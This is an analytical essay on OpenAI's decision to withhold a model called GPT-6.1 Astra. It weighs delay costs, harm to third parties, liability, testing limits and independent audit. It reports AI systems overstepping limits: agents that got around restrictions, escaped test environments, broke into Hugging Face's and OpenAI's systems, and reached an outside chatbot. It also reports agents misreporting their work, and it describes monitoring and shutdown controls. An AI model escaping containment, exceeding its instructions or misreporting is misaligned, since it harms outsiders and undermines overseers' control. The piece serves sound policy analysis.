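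OpenAI considers such a pause damaging because rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to estimate. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models, perhaps only until November.

### Reasons to release sooner

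That difference could still matter. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes for OpenAI that advanced AI could speed up new medicines, strengthen critical infrastructure and help solve old scientific problems. If a model would help researchers find a treatment a month sooner, withholding the model for a month harms the patients who need that treatment. Delay also uses up some of the "defenders window" that Lehane cites, a limited time in which organisations can use the strongest models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools.

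Another reason is that developers learn from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's tests had missed this problem. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

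This is good evidence for limited, monitored use, but not for a quick public release. OpenAI learned of the problem while only its own staff had access to the model and the company could withdraw it immediately.

One argument against holding back a model is that it achieves little if rivals don't do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public. If OpenAI's customers moved to a rival whose agents overstepped just as often, OpenAI would lose money without making anyone safer.

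However, every developer can use this argument, so it would justify a release at almost any level of risk. It is a better argument for common rules than for release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that the companies may find it hard to agree. OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work, but has not said exactly where to set those thresholds.

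Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it does so only sometimes. He agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of an early release, but an agent that oversteps can harm people who don't use the developer's products. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to the developer and that the expected harm to outsiders is $80 million, for which the developer expects to pay $20 million in compensation. The developer would expect to gain $30 million from a release that causes a net loss of $30 million once all the harm to outsiders is counted.

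Full liability would remove that gap, but an injured person may not know which agent caused the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay. Amodei wants both regulation and liability for this kind of harm because he thinks neither is enough alone.

Tests can also miss the failures that matter most. Barez says they cannot show everything a model might do in a new situation. Baronchelli adds that testing one agent at a time may not predict how a group behaves, because group size can change the outcome. He supports OpenAI's decision and compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair for an agent with access to files and bank accounts, except that there is no accepted standard for testing whether an agent follows its instructions, as there is for brakes.

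### Agents that left their test environments

Some of the harm happened before any release. The OpenAI models that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and has since deactivated. Anthropic and Meta separately reported that agents had left their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

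A release requirement could not have prevented the July incident, because nobody had proposed to release the model. Because of the incident, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and monitors all research use of them. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The isolation has since failed at least once, on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. A fast shutdown switch doesn't prevent delays in deciding to use it.

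Internal use is riskier in one respect, because the model is no longer isolated and can affect the systems that OpenAI uses to build its products. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must therefore cover risky internal uses. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes requiring developers to register each new version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a set period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. The requirement would protect testing time from commercial pressure, but some failures appear only in real work.

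The European Commission has taken up the incidents, and by mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which would leave the Commission's powers weakest at the stage where the incidents happened.

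### Can outsiders check the bar?

OpenAI gave up a planned launch, so the decision is evidence that a safety threshold can stop a release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold the model, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A flaw that harmed only third parties would be a harder test of the threshold.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI set the standard before it saw the results, how far the model fell short, or how many earlier models barely passed. Nobody at all can know how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, or whether OpenAI would have released it without the July incident and the public attention that followed.

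An independent body could see some of this information. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats a full safety case as a long-term aim. Lehane supports a California bill that would create a process for approving independent assessors, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. With that access, an evaluator could compare GPT-6.1 Astra's scores with the bar and check when OpenAI set it.
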